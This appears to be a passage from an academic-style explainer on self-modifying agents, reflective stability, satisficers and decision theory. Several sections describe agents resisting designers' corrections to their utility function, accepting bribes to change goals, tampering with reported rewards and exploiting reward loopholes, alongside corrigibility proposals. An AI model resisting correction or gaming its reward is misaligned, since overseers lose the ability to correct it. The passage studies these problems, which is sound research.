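where Q_U(h, a) is the realistic value of taking action a after h, judged by U. The agent may change its policy any number of times, but what it does is always worth as much, by its original utility function, as what the original policy would have done.

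The proof works forward one step at a time. At step 1 the agent chooses the best action, because the theorem assumes that π_1 is optimal. Suppose it also chooses the best action at step t, and consider a successor that would respond badly to some percept, such as a chess player that would blunder if its opponent brought out the queen early. This successor does worse than π_1 after that percept and no better after any other. The agent assigns every percept a probability above zero, so the successor's expected value is lower than that of π_1, and the agent would do better to make the same move but choose π_1 as its next policy. The policy it chooses must therefore respond in the best way to every percept. The same argument then applies at step t + 1 and each later step.

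The paper calls it nearly tautological that an agent that maximises expected U does well by U. The theorem's contribution is to prove that this good behaviour passes from each successor to the next, even though the original agent directly chooses only the first.

The requirement that every percept has some probability also fixes a gap in the corrected definition. A paperclip machine that was certain it would never find gold would accept a successor that didn't value gold paperclips. The agent in Theorem 16 is never certain which percept will come next, so it can't accept a successor that would mishandle any of them. It can still accept one that would mishandle a situation that only its own choices could bring about. For example, the successor might play terribly after an opening that neither it nor the current agent would ever choose. It won't lose any games because of this weakness as long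 as nobody else chooses its moves.

### The earlier arguments for goal preservation

The theorems are a response to Omohundro's (2007) informal argument, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In the talk based on that paper, Omohundro pointed out that when a system changes itself, it affects everything it does afterward. An improvement to its algorithms keeps helping, but a mistake that subtly altered its goals could make it behave badly, by its current standards, for its whole future. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, and to state its goals explicitly so that its future versions can make further changes that serve them.

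This argument assumes a system that can predict the effects of its actions at least roughly and that judges those effects by its present goals. These are the two features of the realistic agent. Omohundro treats them as part of being an intelligent system, but Theorems 14 and 15 describe agents that maximise a well-defined value and lack one or the other. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* warns that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of these two faulty kinds of agent. It also warns that the incentive to self-modify arises when an agent optimises the utility of each moment, as in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

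Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved one version of Omohundro's claim. Hibbard's agent also chooses an action and a next policy at each step, and values them as the realistic agent does. Proposition 4 states that this agent always keeps its current policy. The proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict gain.

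The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, then that policy would do strictly better than the agent's own after at least one possible percept. But the agent's own policy by definition picks the best available combination of action and next policy after every history, so no policy can do strictly better.

Without the assumption about strict gains, the argument shows only that keeping the current policy is among the best options, and some other option might tie with it. Theorem 16 drops the assumption and covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties in favour of change. This result is more useful for safety because the agent might follow any optimal policy, so a designer wants to know that none of them will go wrong.

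*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* adds that Hibbard's statement also holds for ignorant agents. They consider every self-modification exactly as good as staying the same, so a rule against changing without a strict gain keeps them as they are. Reflective equilibrium, as defined here, includes that rule, so an ignorant chess player is in equilibrium, but only because it doesn't see that the command would affect its play. If the command came with a slightly better move in the first game, the agent would choose it and ruin the second game.

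### Tampering, bribes and ties

Theorem 16 covers changes to the utility function but not to the percepts it takes as input. Suppose the chess player finds another command, which makes the interface report a reward of 1 after every game from the second one on. Its utility function is the reported reward, so the command is worth 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, compared with 1.2 for playing honestly. The realistic agent refused to make its utility function always return 1, but it submits this command because the unchanged function will then return 1 from the second game on.

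The chess agent can make its utility function always return 1 because of a flaw in that function, not in how the agent values the future. Hibbard proposed defining utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one of the paper's examples, an agent observes a variable in its environment and earns utility by matching the variable's next value. It can predict that value on three out of four steps and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is 0.875. The agent could feed itself false observations but doesn't, because it would lose track of the variable and its average utility would drop to 0.5. Hibbard presents this as a demonstration by example, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

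The theorem's assumption that percepts don't depend on self-modifications also excludes cases in which others respond to the change. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which may make others more willing to deal with it. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a realistic agent in charge of a car factory and found that it doesn't always preserve its reward function. When somebody offers it free cars in return for altering the function, it turns down small bribes but accepts large enough ones. The agent is right to accept under the corrected definition, because the free cars are worth more, by its current function, than what it expects to lose through the change.

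Holtman's factory also shows that an agent can be indifferent to some changes in its utility function. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, so at first it builds only petrol cars. It is indifferent to raising the reward for electric cars at this stage to 1.5, because its successor would still build petrol cars. It refuses to raise the reward to 2, because the successor might then build either kind. Theorem 16 allows the utility function to change as long as the agent's behaviour remains as good as before, judged by the original function.

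Preserving a utility function is only as desirable as the function itself. If the designers try to correct a mistake in U, a realistic agent will resist for the same reason it refused the constant function. Holtman proposes compensating the agent in utility for whatever it would lose when people change its goals, so that it has no reason to resist the change or to cause it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) takes a related approach, converting a goal into a version that accepts updates sent through designated channels.

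A realistic agent might also remove useful habits. Designers often make a learning agent occasionally try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. The agent usually estimates that these experiments lower its expected utility, so it may modify itself to stop making them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a broader conflict, in which changes that raise an agent's expected performance also erode the conditions it needs for future learning. A realistic agent would take such a loss into account if it expected the learning to help it maximize U, but not if the learning would have shown that U was wrong.

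### Agents that can't calculate every consequence

The agents in the theorems know exactly what effects each self-modification would have. Everitt and his co-authors called relaxing this assumption an important next step, and work published in 2026 has begun to study agents that have to estimate those effects.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the realistic agent's rule to ordinary reinforcement learning. Its agent treats each new experience as a possible self-modification, because learning from it may change what the agent does and values. If the reward differs noticeably from what the agent predicted, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies by its current estimate of value, and learns from the experience only if the copy trained on it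 scores at least as well as the other.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, each with a way to earn reward without doing the intended task. In one grid world, the agent is supposed to prefer diamonds to rocks, but it can flip a switch that makes a rock give a reward of 10 instead of −1. Standard learning algorithms exploited such loopholes, while agents using the new method did about as well at the intended tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The rule prevented some of the tampering that Theorem 16 does not cover, because the agent evaluated the effects of a suspicious reward using values it had learned earlier. It therefore needs some initial experience free of exploits, since an agent that had learned from the start that flipped rocks give 10 would have no basis for rejecting that reward.

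If the agent's estimates are always within ε of the true value, the method guarantees that learning from an accepted experience leaves the agent at most 2ε worse off than ignoring it. This limits the loss from a single update, but small losses can add up. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on a bounded test and lowers the true score. The standard of success stays the same throughout, so an agent can get steadily worse at its original goal without adopting a new one.

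Moser and colleagues also prove that no program can correctly decide, for every proposed update, whether it would be an improvement. Suppose such a program existed and the current agent fails at some task. Someone could write an update that runs the program on the update's own code, then fails at the task if the program approves it and succeeds if the program rejects it, so the program would be wrong either way. The result also holds for programs that decide partly at random with a limited chance of error.

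A program that rejects every update will never approve a bad one. The realistic agent in Theorem 16 loses nothing this way, because its original policy is already the best one possible, but an agent with a mediocre policy would miss every chance to improve.

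## A satisficer choosing its successor

The realistic chess player always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which makes it a maximiser. A satisficer has a utility function and a threshold, and it accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches the threshold, even if a better plan exists.

Suppose a satisficer values each paperclip at 1 and has a threshold of 10. It plans to hand its work over to one of two successors, both with its own utility function. It expects the first, another satisficer, to make 11 paperclips, and the second, a maximiser, to make 15. The satisficer scores both by its current utility function, as the corrected definition requires, and approves both because they pass the threshold. It has no reason to insist on either the extra four paperclips or a successor that chooses as it does.

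### Consistency, equilibrium and stability

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve at least one successor of its own kind. The satisficer is consistent because it approves the successor it expects to make 11 paperclips. (A causal decision theorist who expects others to predict its choices is not consistent.) An agent is reflectively stable if it would refuse every successor of a different kind. The satisficer isn't stable, because it also approves the maximiser. The Alignment Forum's *reflective stability* uses satisficers to show that an agent can be consistent without being stable.

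According to Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, a paperclip maximiser's values are stable only if it understands how its code affects the world. A less advanced agent might not know which changes would preserve that understanding.

Reflective equilibrium falls between consistency and stability. Suppose the satisficer would also make 11 paperclips if it stayed as it is. Becoming a maximiser has a higher expected utility, 15 rather than 11, but an agent that always acted on that comparison would already be a maximiser. In the general form of the corrected definition, the agent values each change by its own decision procedure, and a satisficer's procedure only separates plans that pass from those that fail. Staying the same and becoming a maximiser both pass, so the satisficer ranks neither above the other and is in equilibrium. It stays as it is under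 the strict-gain convention, but might switch without it.

Maximisers can also be in equilibrium without being stable. The paperclip machine that was certain it would never find gold expected to lose nothing by creating a successor that valued only steel paperclips.

### A satisficer that has to change

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer that can improve itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to become a maximiser. For any utility function U, a maximiser leads to at least as high an expected U as a satisficer, unless other agents penalise maximisers, because the maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it could also meet the threshold by becoming a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self. This is the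 easier option if the original plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple.

Several commenters correctly objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, but it has no reason not to change either. Its threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan it picks, so its behaviour depends on some further rule, such as taking the first acceptable plan it finds. A satisficer that searched simple plans first might well find "become a maximiser" before anything else.

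A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally has a threshold of 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can reach her threshold by becoming a maximiser but not by remaining a satisficer.

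Another of Armstrong's posts, *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, concludes from situations like this that satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent, whereas *reflective stability* counts them as consistent. The game show suggests that the two posts differ over what counts as the same kind of agent. Sally could also reach 9 by raising her threshold to 10, because she would then refuse the first offer. She approves of becoming a different satisficer but not of keeping her threshold of 9, so she is consistent if all satisficers count as the same kind of agent.

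| Agent | Consistent | In equilibrium | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally before the coin toss | Yes, if she can raise her threshold | No | No |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 10, expecting 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paperclip maximiser, in ordinary circumstances | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sally's problem arises because she makes each choice separately. Some commenters pointed out that she wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she followed updateless decision theory, which has an agent choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. She would choose to refuse the 9, since that is the only strategy that reaches her threshold. Such an agent often behaves like a maximiser but isn't quite one, because when several strategies reach its threshold, it can still choose among them as it did before.

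Other commenters thought that Armstrong had defined satisficers badly. On their definition, a satisficer aims for a set number of paperclips rather than a set expected number. It maximises the expected value of a different utility function, V, which is 1 if it reaches its target and 0 otherwise. If its target is 9, it prefers 20 paperclips for certain to a 90% chance of an astronomical number. A maximiser of U would take the gamble, so the V agent has no reason to become one.

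The two definitions also differ on long shots. A 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it passes Sally's threshold, but it is almost worthless to an agent that needs at least 9 paperclips. Armstrong replied that an agent of this second type is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so under either definition satisficers are maximisers or tend to become them.

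A satisficer could instead require that its expected utility never fall below the threshold again. A commenter objected that an agent already above the threshold could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since its estimate would never fall without new information.

### A leader who chooses a successor

Satisficers don't reliably choose successors like themselves. Among agents that choose based purely on outcomes, only maximisers always do, according to a theorem in the LessWrong post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even preferences.

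The post offers this as an improvement on older arguments for maximising expected utility. The best known of these starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and defends them with "money pumps". Someone who prefers bread to an apple, chocolate to bread and an apple to chocolate will pay a little for each swap from apple to bread to chocolate and back to apple, and end up where they started but poorer. The post objects that an agent need not want money, and that someone might enjoy going in circles, for instance if the three options were cities to visit. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, objects more broadly in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (ones that are worse than some available alternative) unless we can represent it as maximising expected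 utility. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist.

In the succession theorem, a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome in a fixed, finite set. A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action the agent can take. Every scenario has the same finite number of actions, at least two, and only their position in the list identifies them. The agent responds with a probability for each action, and may put all the probability on one.

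An agent is a consequentialist, in the post's sense, if its response depends only on the list of lotteries. This is far weaker than the usual meaning in ethics. An agent that always takes the first action is a consequentialist, and so is one that gives each outcome a number and picks the action whose expected value is closest to 12.

In a succession setup, a retiring leader must choose a successor, who will then face a scenario. When choosing, the leader knows only how likely each scenario is, and these probabilities don't depend on who takes over. For each candidate, the leader can work out an overall lottery by averaging the lotteries that the candidate would produce in the different scenarios, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. So the leader's choice is also a scenario, with one action for each candidate.

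The simplest definition of reflective stability would require the leader to pick, in every setup, a candidate who would respond exactly as the leader would in each scenario. The post weakens this requirement in three steps:

1. There may be no such candidate, so the leader only has to pick one when one is available.
2. Two different actions may have exactly the same consequences, so a candidate only has to produce the same lottery as the leader in each scenario. The post calls such a candidate a valid successor.
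3. There may be several valid successors, or some mixture of other candidates may give the same overall result. Whenever a valid successor is available, the leader therefore only has to bring about the same overall lottery as that successor would.

Weakening the requirement strengthens the theorem, because more agents meet it and the theorem still shows that they are all maximisers. For a given set of outcomes and number of actions, a consequentialist is reflectively stable for every number of scenarios if and only if it maximises expected utility.

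### Two setups that look the same

The walker with the umbrella can illustrate the proof because her walk has three possible outcomes: wet, dry with an umbrella, and dry with her hands free. A second walker is cautious in mild weather but gambles in bad weather.

| Scenario | If she takes the umbrella | If she leaves it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Dry with umbrella for certain | 20% wet, 80% hands free | Take it |
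| Storm | 75% wet, 25% dry with umbrella | 80% wet, 20% hands free | Leave it |

No utility function fits both choices, although each may seem reasonable and people often choose this way. The pattern is a version of the Allais paradox. If being wet has utility 0 and being dry with hands free has utility 10, taking the umbrella in a shower implies that being dry with an umbrella is worth more than 8. Leaving it behind in a storm implies that a quarter of that value is less than 2, so the full value must also be less than 8, which is a contradiction.

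Now suppose this walker has to appoint an assistant to pack for her next walk, which is equally likely to take place in a shower or a storm. The first candidate would pack as she would. The second would take the umbrella in both. Averaging over the weather gives these lotteries:

| Candidate | Wet | Dry with umbrella | Hands free |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Second | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |

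To be stable, she has to appoint the first candidate.

In another setup, the weather is equally likely to be a shower or a flood. In a flood, she has a 75% chance of getting wet and a 25% chance of being dry with an umbrella, whatever anyone packs. In a shower, the first candidate would leave the umbrella at home a quarter of the time, giving a 5% chance of getting wet, a 75% chance of being dry with an umbrella and a 20% chance of being dry with her hands free. The second would always take it in a shower, as she herself would. When we average over the shower and the flood, we get the same two lotteries as before, in the same order. But now the second candidate is the valid successor, so she has to appoint that one.

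A consequentialist considers only the lotteries, so this walker has to make the same choice in both setups, and that choice will be wrong in at least one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the same mixture can't match both required lotteries. She is therefore not reflectively stable.

The same construction works for any agent with this type of inconsistency. In a shower, the walker could have shifted her chances by d = (+5, −25, +20) percentage points, by leaving the umbrella a quarter of the time. In a storm, she could have shifted them by −d, by taking it. The post calls a direction "free" if the agent could have moved its lottery some distance that way by choosing differently. Write L₁ and L₂ for the lotteries the agent chooses in two scenarios. If it could have had L₁ + d in one and L₂ − d in the other, we can always build two matching setups, because

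½L₁ + ½L₂ = ½(L₁ + d) + ½(L₂ − d).

The left side is what a valid successor produces when the scenarios are equally likely. The right side is what a different candidate produces if we replace the second scenario with one where every action leads to L₂ − d. If that candidate produces ½L₁ + ½(L₂ − d) in both setups, the leader can't tell the setups apart. It follows that if a direction is free in one scenario, a reflectively stable consequentialist never has the opposite direction free in another (Lemma 1, the proof's first rule).

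The satisficer with a threshold of 10 breaks this rule if it takes the first acceptable plan on its list. It then takes whichever of the plans worth 11 and 15 comes first, although it could have moved towards the other.

The rule also applies within a single scenario. An agent that chose a lottery partway between two others could have moved towards either of them, and these directions are opposite. A stable agent therefore never randomises between actions that lead to different lotteries.

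### From rejected moves to a utility function

The rest of the proof concerns the set of all moves, across all scenarios, that a stable agent could have made but didn't. Lemma 2 shows that any weighted average of two moves in this set is also in the set. If the agent passes up d₁ in one scenario and d₂ in another, we can construct a setup where these scenarios have probabilities p and 1 − p and one candidate successor would make both moves. Choosing this candidate instead of a valid successor would change the overall lottery by p d₁ + (1 − p) d₂. Because the choice of a successor is itself a scenario, this average is another move that the agent passes up. It can't be zero, since d₁ and d₂ would then point in opposite directions and break the rule.

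With three outcomes, we can draw lotteries as points in a triangle whose corners are the outcomes, and moves as arrows in the triangle's plane. We draw all the rejected moves from one starting point. No two of them are opposite, and the average of any two is also a rejected move. Lemma 3 applies the hyperplane separation theorem to the set of rejected moves and the set of their reversals. Under this theorem, we can draw a boundary between any two convex sets with no point in common (a set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points). In the triangle, the boundary is a straight line through the starting point, with no rejected moves on one side.

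An arrow at right angles to this line, pointing away from the rejected moves, has one component for each outcome. In each scenario, the agent picks a lottery at least as far in the arrow's direction as any other available lottery. The agent therefore maximises expected utility, with the arrow's components as the utilities of the outcomes.

There can be only one such direction. Suppose there were two, and start from a lottery in which every outcome is possible. One action could move this lottery slightly in one direction, and another could move it equally far in the other. The agent would have to choose the first action to follow one direction and the second to follow the other, so it couldn't follow both.

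The original walker has utilities of 0, 5 and 10. We can find the direction of her utility function by subtracting the average from each utility and scaling the resulting vector to length 1. We can do the same with her other utility functions, and with one that always returns 1,000.

| Utilities (wet, umbrella, hands free) | After subtracting the average | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | −5, 0, 5 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 |
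| 100, 105, 110 | −5, 0, 5 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 |
| 2, 4, 8 | −2.67, −0.67, 3.33 | −0.62, −0.15, 0.77 |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 | None |

When the chance of rain is 60%, taking the umbrella scores 0 in the original direction and leaving it scores 0.6 × (−0.71) + 0.4 × 0.71 = −0.14, so she takes it. In the respaced direction, which is only about 11 degrees away, taking it scores −0.15 and leaving it scores −0.06, so she leaves it.

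### Ties, and the proof in reverse

A single direction may not determine every choice. If the chance of rain is 50%, taking the umbrella and leaving it both score 0 for the original walker, so in the standard theory she could do either. But if she took the umbrella in some such ties and left it in others, she would have opposite directions free and would not be reflectively stable.

Lemma 4 breaks ties by applying the separation argument again, but only to the moves that lie on the boundary. This yields a second direction, at right angles to the first. In the walker's triangle, only two such directions are possible. If the direction ranks the middle outcome above an even mixture of the extremes, she takes the umbrella in every tie, and if it ranks the mixture higher, she leaves the umbrella in every tie. With more outcomes, further ties may remain, and the argument repeats until there is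 one fewer direction than there are outcomes. The agent consults the directions in order, using each one only to break ties left by the earlier ones.

The theorem's maximisers are stricter than ordinary ones because they are never indifferent between different lotteries. The original walker was indifferent between carrying an umbrella and a coin toss between the other two outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom requires some such gamble to exist, so a reflectively stable consequentialist with three or more outcomes violates it. Its utility function also cannot be constant, because an agent with a constant function could pick anything, and according to the post, arbitrary behaviour is obviously not reflectively stable.

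Lemma 5 proves the converse, that these strict maximisers are always reflectively stable. Suppose the original walker appoints an assistant for a day when the chance of rain is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. An assistant who chooses as she does will take the umbrella in the first case, for an expected utility of 5, and leave it in the second, for 8, which averages 6.5. An assistant who always leaves it would get 4 and 8, which averages 6. No assistant can do better than one who chooses as she does, because she gets the best available result in each case. If another candidate ties in the first direction, the same argument applies to the second direction, and so on. A candidate who ties in every direction produces the same overall lottery, so choosing them is harmless.

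### Utility without a zero or a unit

The table of directions shows that adding 100 to a utility function changes nothing, because both versions have the same direction. According to the post, the agent has exactly one direction, and the freedom to add constants or multiply by positive numbers appears only when we express that direction by giving each outcome a number. Numbers also make it tempting to imagine utilities that are infinite or grow without limit, but a direction has no size.

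Using directions rules out added constants more neatly than rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1, and it also excludes the function that always returns 1,000, which has no direction. But it doesn't fix the naive definition, because the function that values only the sunrise does have a direction, and the paperclip machine would still score higher by adopting it.

Directions don't provide a common unit for comparing agents either. If we scale every arrow to length 1, the unit depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. For example, if we split "wet" into "wet in the morning" and "wet in the afternoon", each with utility 0, the walker's preferences stay the same, but one point of her utility now corresponds to 0.12 units along her arrow instead of 0.14. According to the post, anyone who wants to compare utilities across agents has to argue for a particular way of doing so.

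### What the theorem leaves out

The second walker failed because she couldn't tell which candidate packed as she did. If she could interview them, she could appoint the like-minded one in both setups and would always pass her habits on, despite her odd preferences. The theorem excludes this because a leader who looks for someone similar is responding to more than the lotteries. Without that restriction, any behaviour could be stable. The theorem shows that an agent that judges candidates purely by results can always preserve its own behaviour only if it maximises expected utility.

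An agent that fails the test may not be irrational. The walker can keep packing as usual until she meets a setup in which she fails it. If she then appoints the wrong candidate in the storm setup, her successor will take the umbrella in both kinds of weather, as a maximiser would if being dry with an umbrella were worth more than 8. The post gives a similar reason for caring about stability, which is that organisations keep their behaviour if their leaders choose successors like themselves and lose it otherwise.

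The post acknowledges that people rarely choose their own successors, but expresses the hope that something like the theorem applies to thought, because forming a plan now partly determines who will respond to whatever happens next. It also lists reasons for doubt. For example, people can care about the thoughts themselves, and thinking improves their predictions, so the probabilities of what they will observe don't stay fixed.

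In the comments, one reader asked what counts as an outcome. Someone may want to climb a mountain for its own sake. This person isn't a consequentialist in the post's sense if outcomes exclude the act of climbing, but if outcomes include it, everyone who maximises expected utility is trivially a consequentialist. The author replied that the theorem requires every action to be able to lead to every outcome in some scenario. If outcomes included the climb, there would have to be a scenario in which climbing the mountain certainly results in not having climbed it. The author suggested treating actions as something more basic, such as signals to the muscles, and the climb as a result of them. The reader answered that a dancer may value the movements themselves. The author had already accepted that the theorem fails for agents who care directly about actions.

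Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, raises a related difficulty for arguments of this type. If outcomes include everything an agent cares about, the same outcome may not be possible in different decision problems. The second walker might say that getting wet in a shower is worse than getting wet in a storm, because in a shower she would blame herself for leaving a good umbrella at home. If so, "wet" is really two outcomes, and her choices may fit a utility function after all. But "wet, and to blame for it" can't happen on a day when she has no umbrella to leave behind, so the theorem no longer applies to her.

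The result also requires a finite number of outcomes, because its proof uses a form of the hyperplane separation theorem that holds only in finitely many dimensions, and each outcome adds a dimension. It covers a machine that can make paperclips up to some maximum, however large, but not one that could make any number of them. The post mentions that the result also doesn't cover infinite ethics, which deals with worlds containing infinite amounts of value.

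The leader's choice also must not affect which scenario the successor will face. Suppose the original walker has a neighbour who knows how her assistants pack. On days with a 60% chance of rain, the neighbour drives her to a dry trail, but only if her assistant never carries an umbrella. An assistant who never carries one would then be worth 10 on those days and 8 on the others, or 9 overall. An assistant who packs as the walker would is still worth 6.5. So the walker should appoint the assistant who packs differently from her, even though she maximises expected utility.

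## A causal decision theorist who expects Newcomb's problem

An agent may be content with its utility function but expect to get more of what it wants from a successor that chooses differently, because somebody else responds to how the successor chooses. The walker whose neighbour knew how her assistants packed was in this position. The standard example is a causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's problem.

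The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only box B, and otherwise left it empty.

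A causal decision theorist values an act by what it would cause, and choosing now cannot change what is in box B. Let p be the probability that box B is full, and suppose the theorist values every dollar equally. Taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the theorist takes both.

Evidential decision theory uses the probability that the box is full given the act. If the agent takes one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the agent takes both, there is a 99% chance that the box is empty, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box.

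### A scan tomorrow and a scan yesterday

Suppose the agent is a computer program that follows causal decision theory. On Tuesday, it can rewrite itself as a one-boxer, an agent that takes only box B. On Wednesday, the predictor will scan its code and fill box B or leave it empty. The program will face the boxes on Friday.

The program can affect what is in the box by rewriting itself, because the scan will find the new code. If it keeps its current code, the predictor will probably see that it takes both boxes, so the program's expected payoff is $11,000. If it becomes a one-boxer, its expected payoff is $990,000. The program reaches these figures by causal reasoning alone, so by causal decision theory's own standard it should stop following that theory, which means it is not in equilibrium.

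Suppose the predictor scanned the code on Monday instead. The program expects that the predictor saw a two-boxer, so it thinks there is a 1% chance that box B is full. Nothing it does on Tuesday can change Monday's scan. If it becomes a one-boxer, the chance is still 1%, and it will leave $1,000 behind.

| Day of the scan | Stay a causal decision theorist | Become a one-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | $11,000 | $990,000 |
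| Monday | $11,000 | $10,000 |

The figures in the bottom row depend on the 1%, but the $1,000 difference doesn't. The program would pay up to $1,000 to stop someone from turning it into a one-boxer.

If the predictor can work out from a program's code on Monday what the program will do to itself on Tuesday, programs that rewrite themselves after a Monday scan usually find a million in the box. A causal decision theorist can know this and still decline to rewrite itself, because doing so would not affect the scan's result.

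Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show the same reversal without a predictor. A program is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Before the copying, the program rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. After the copying, each program regards the other's choice as independent of its own and expects to gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Neither rewrites itself, although they are still identical and would make the same change. The program's preferences stay the same, but it behaves differently because it can no longer causally affect the copy.

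### The successor it builds

A program that can rewrite itself in any way has better options than becoming one that always one-boxes. Suppose it expects to face two Newcomb problems on Friday, one based on Monday's scan and one on Wednesday's. The table gives the value that the program calculates on Tuesday for each of three successors.

| Successor | Monday's scan | Wednesday's scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
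| Causal decision theorist | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| Always takes one box | $10,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one box only if the scan came after the rewrite | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |

The program picks the successor that discriminates between the scans. Arbital calls this successor *Son of CDT*, where CDT stands for causal decision theory. In general, according to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that follows CDT at time t wants its successor to choose, from then on, whatever would have been best judging by the effects of a decision at time t.

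The exception for old scans is expensive. A program that had one-boxed from the start would average $990,000 on each problem, or $1,980,000 in total. The exception also doesn't expire with time, because it depends on what the rewrite could affect, and the date of the scan is only a rough guide to that. If somebody kept a copy of Monday's code and the predictor scanned that copy on Thursday, the successor would still take both boxes. A comment on the LessWrong post *Can you control the past* describes the same limit, saying that the successor continues to neglect correlations that existed before the self-modification.

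Although the successor sometimes takes one box, it doesn't reason like an evidential decision theorist. In the smoking lesion problem, a hidden lesion makes people love smoking and also usually gives them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. An evidential decision theorist doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments, to take one box and not to smoke. It accepts the first if the prediction hasn't been made yet, but rejects the second because it would give up a pleasure without removing the lesion. Its successor therefore takes one box and smokes.

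### Why the successor stays as it is

Under causal decision theory, the program evaluates each choice from the time at which it makes it. On Tuesday it treats Wednesday's scan as something it can affect, but on Friday it doesn't. The successor still evaluates its choices from Tuesday's standpoint, so even on Friday it treats the scan as something it can affect.

Suppose somebody offers on Thursday to turn the successor back into an ordinary causal decision theorist. Judged from Tuesday, accepting is a bad policy, because Wednesday's scan would have revealed an agent that was going to revert and take both boxes. The successor would then expect $11,000 instead of $990,000. Somebody else offers to make it take one box after Monday's scan as well. Judged from Tuesday, accepting would give up $1,000 without affecting that scan. The successor refuses both offers, so it is in equilibrium.

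Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, is also stable but makes no exception for old scans. One of the two ideas Soares and Fallenstein distinguish in it is to choose a whole policy in advance and stick to it, which would have helped Sally on the game show. The successor does something similar from Tuesday onwards.

The other idea is that a decision is the output of an algorithm, and the same algorithm can run in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are adding 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, the model will reach the same decision as the agent. When an updateless agent considers taking one box, it imagines that the model also takes one box, so it expects to find the million whether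 the scan was on Monday or Wednesday. Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, and functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, rely on the same idea. The idea is hard to make precise, because the agent has to consider what would follow if an algorithm returned something that it doesn't in fact return. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares called the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory.

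Arbital mentions two self-endorsing designs, the successor and the updateless agent, but there are more. A program that first rewrote itself on Thursday would treat a scan from Wednesday the same way that a program rewritten on Tuesday treats a scan from Monday, so each possible rewriting date leads to a different stable successor.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a rule that puts the boundary at the beginning of an agent's life. Under "cohesive decision theory", an agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do, judging by the beliefs and utilities it started with, even if it never made a plan. The causal version recommends taking one box if the prediction was made during the agent's lifetime and both if it was made before the agent was born. Reflective equilibrium therefore excludes causal decision theory for agents that expect problems like Newcomb's, but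 it doesn't determine what should replace it. The theory an agent ends up with depends on which theory it started with and when it could first change.

### An evidential decision theorist and the transparent boxes

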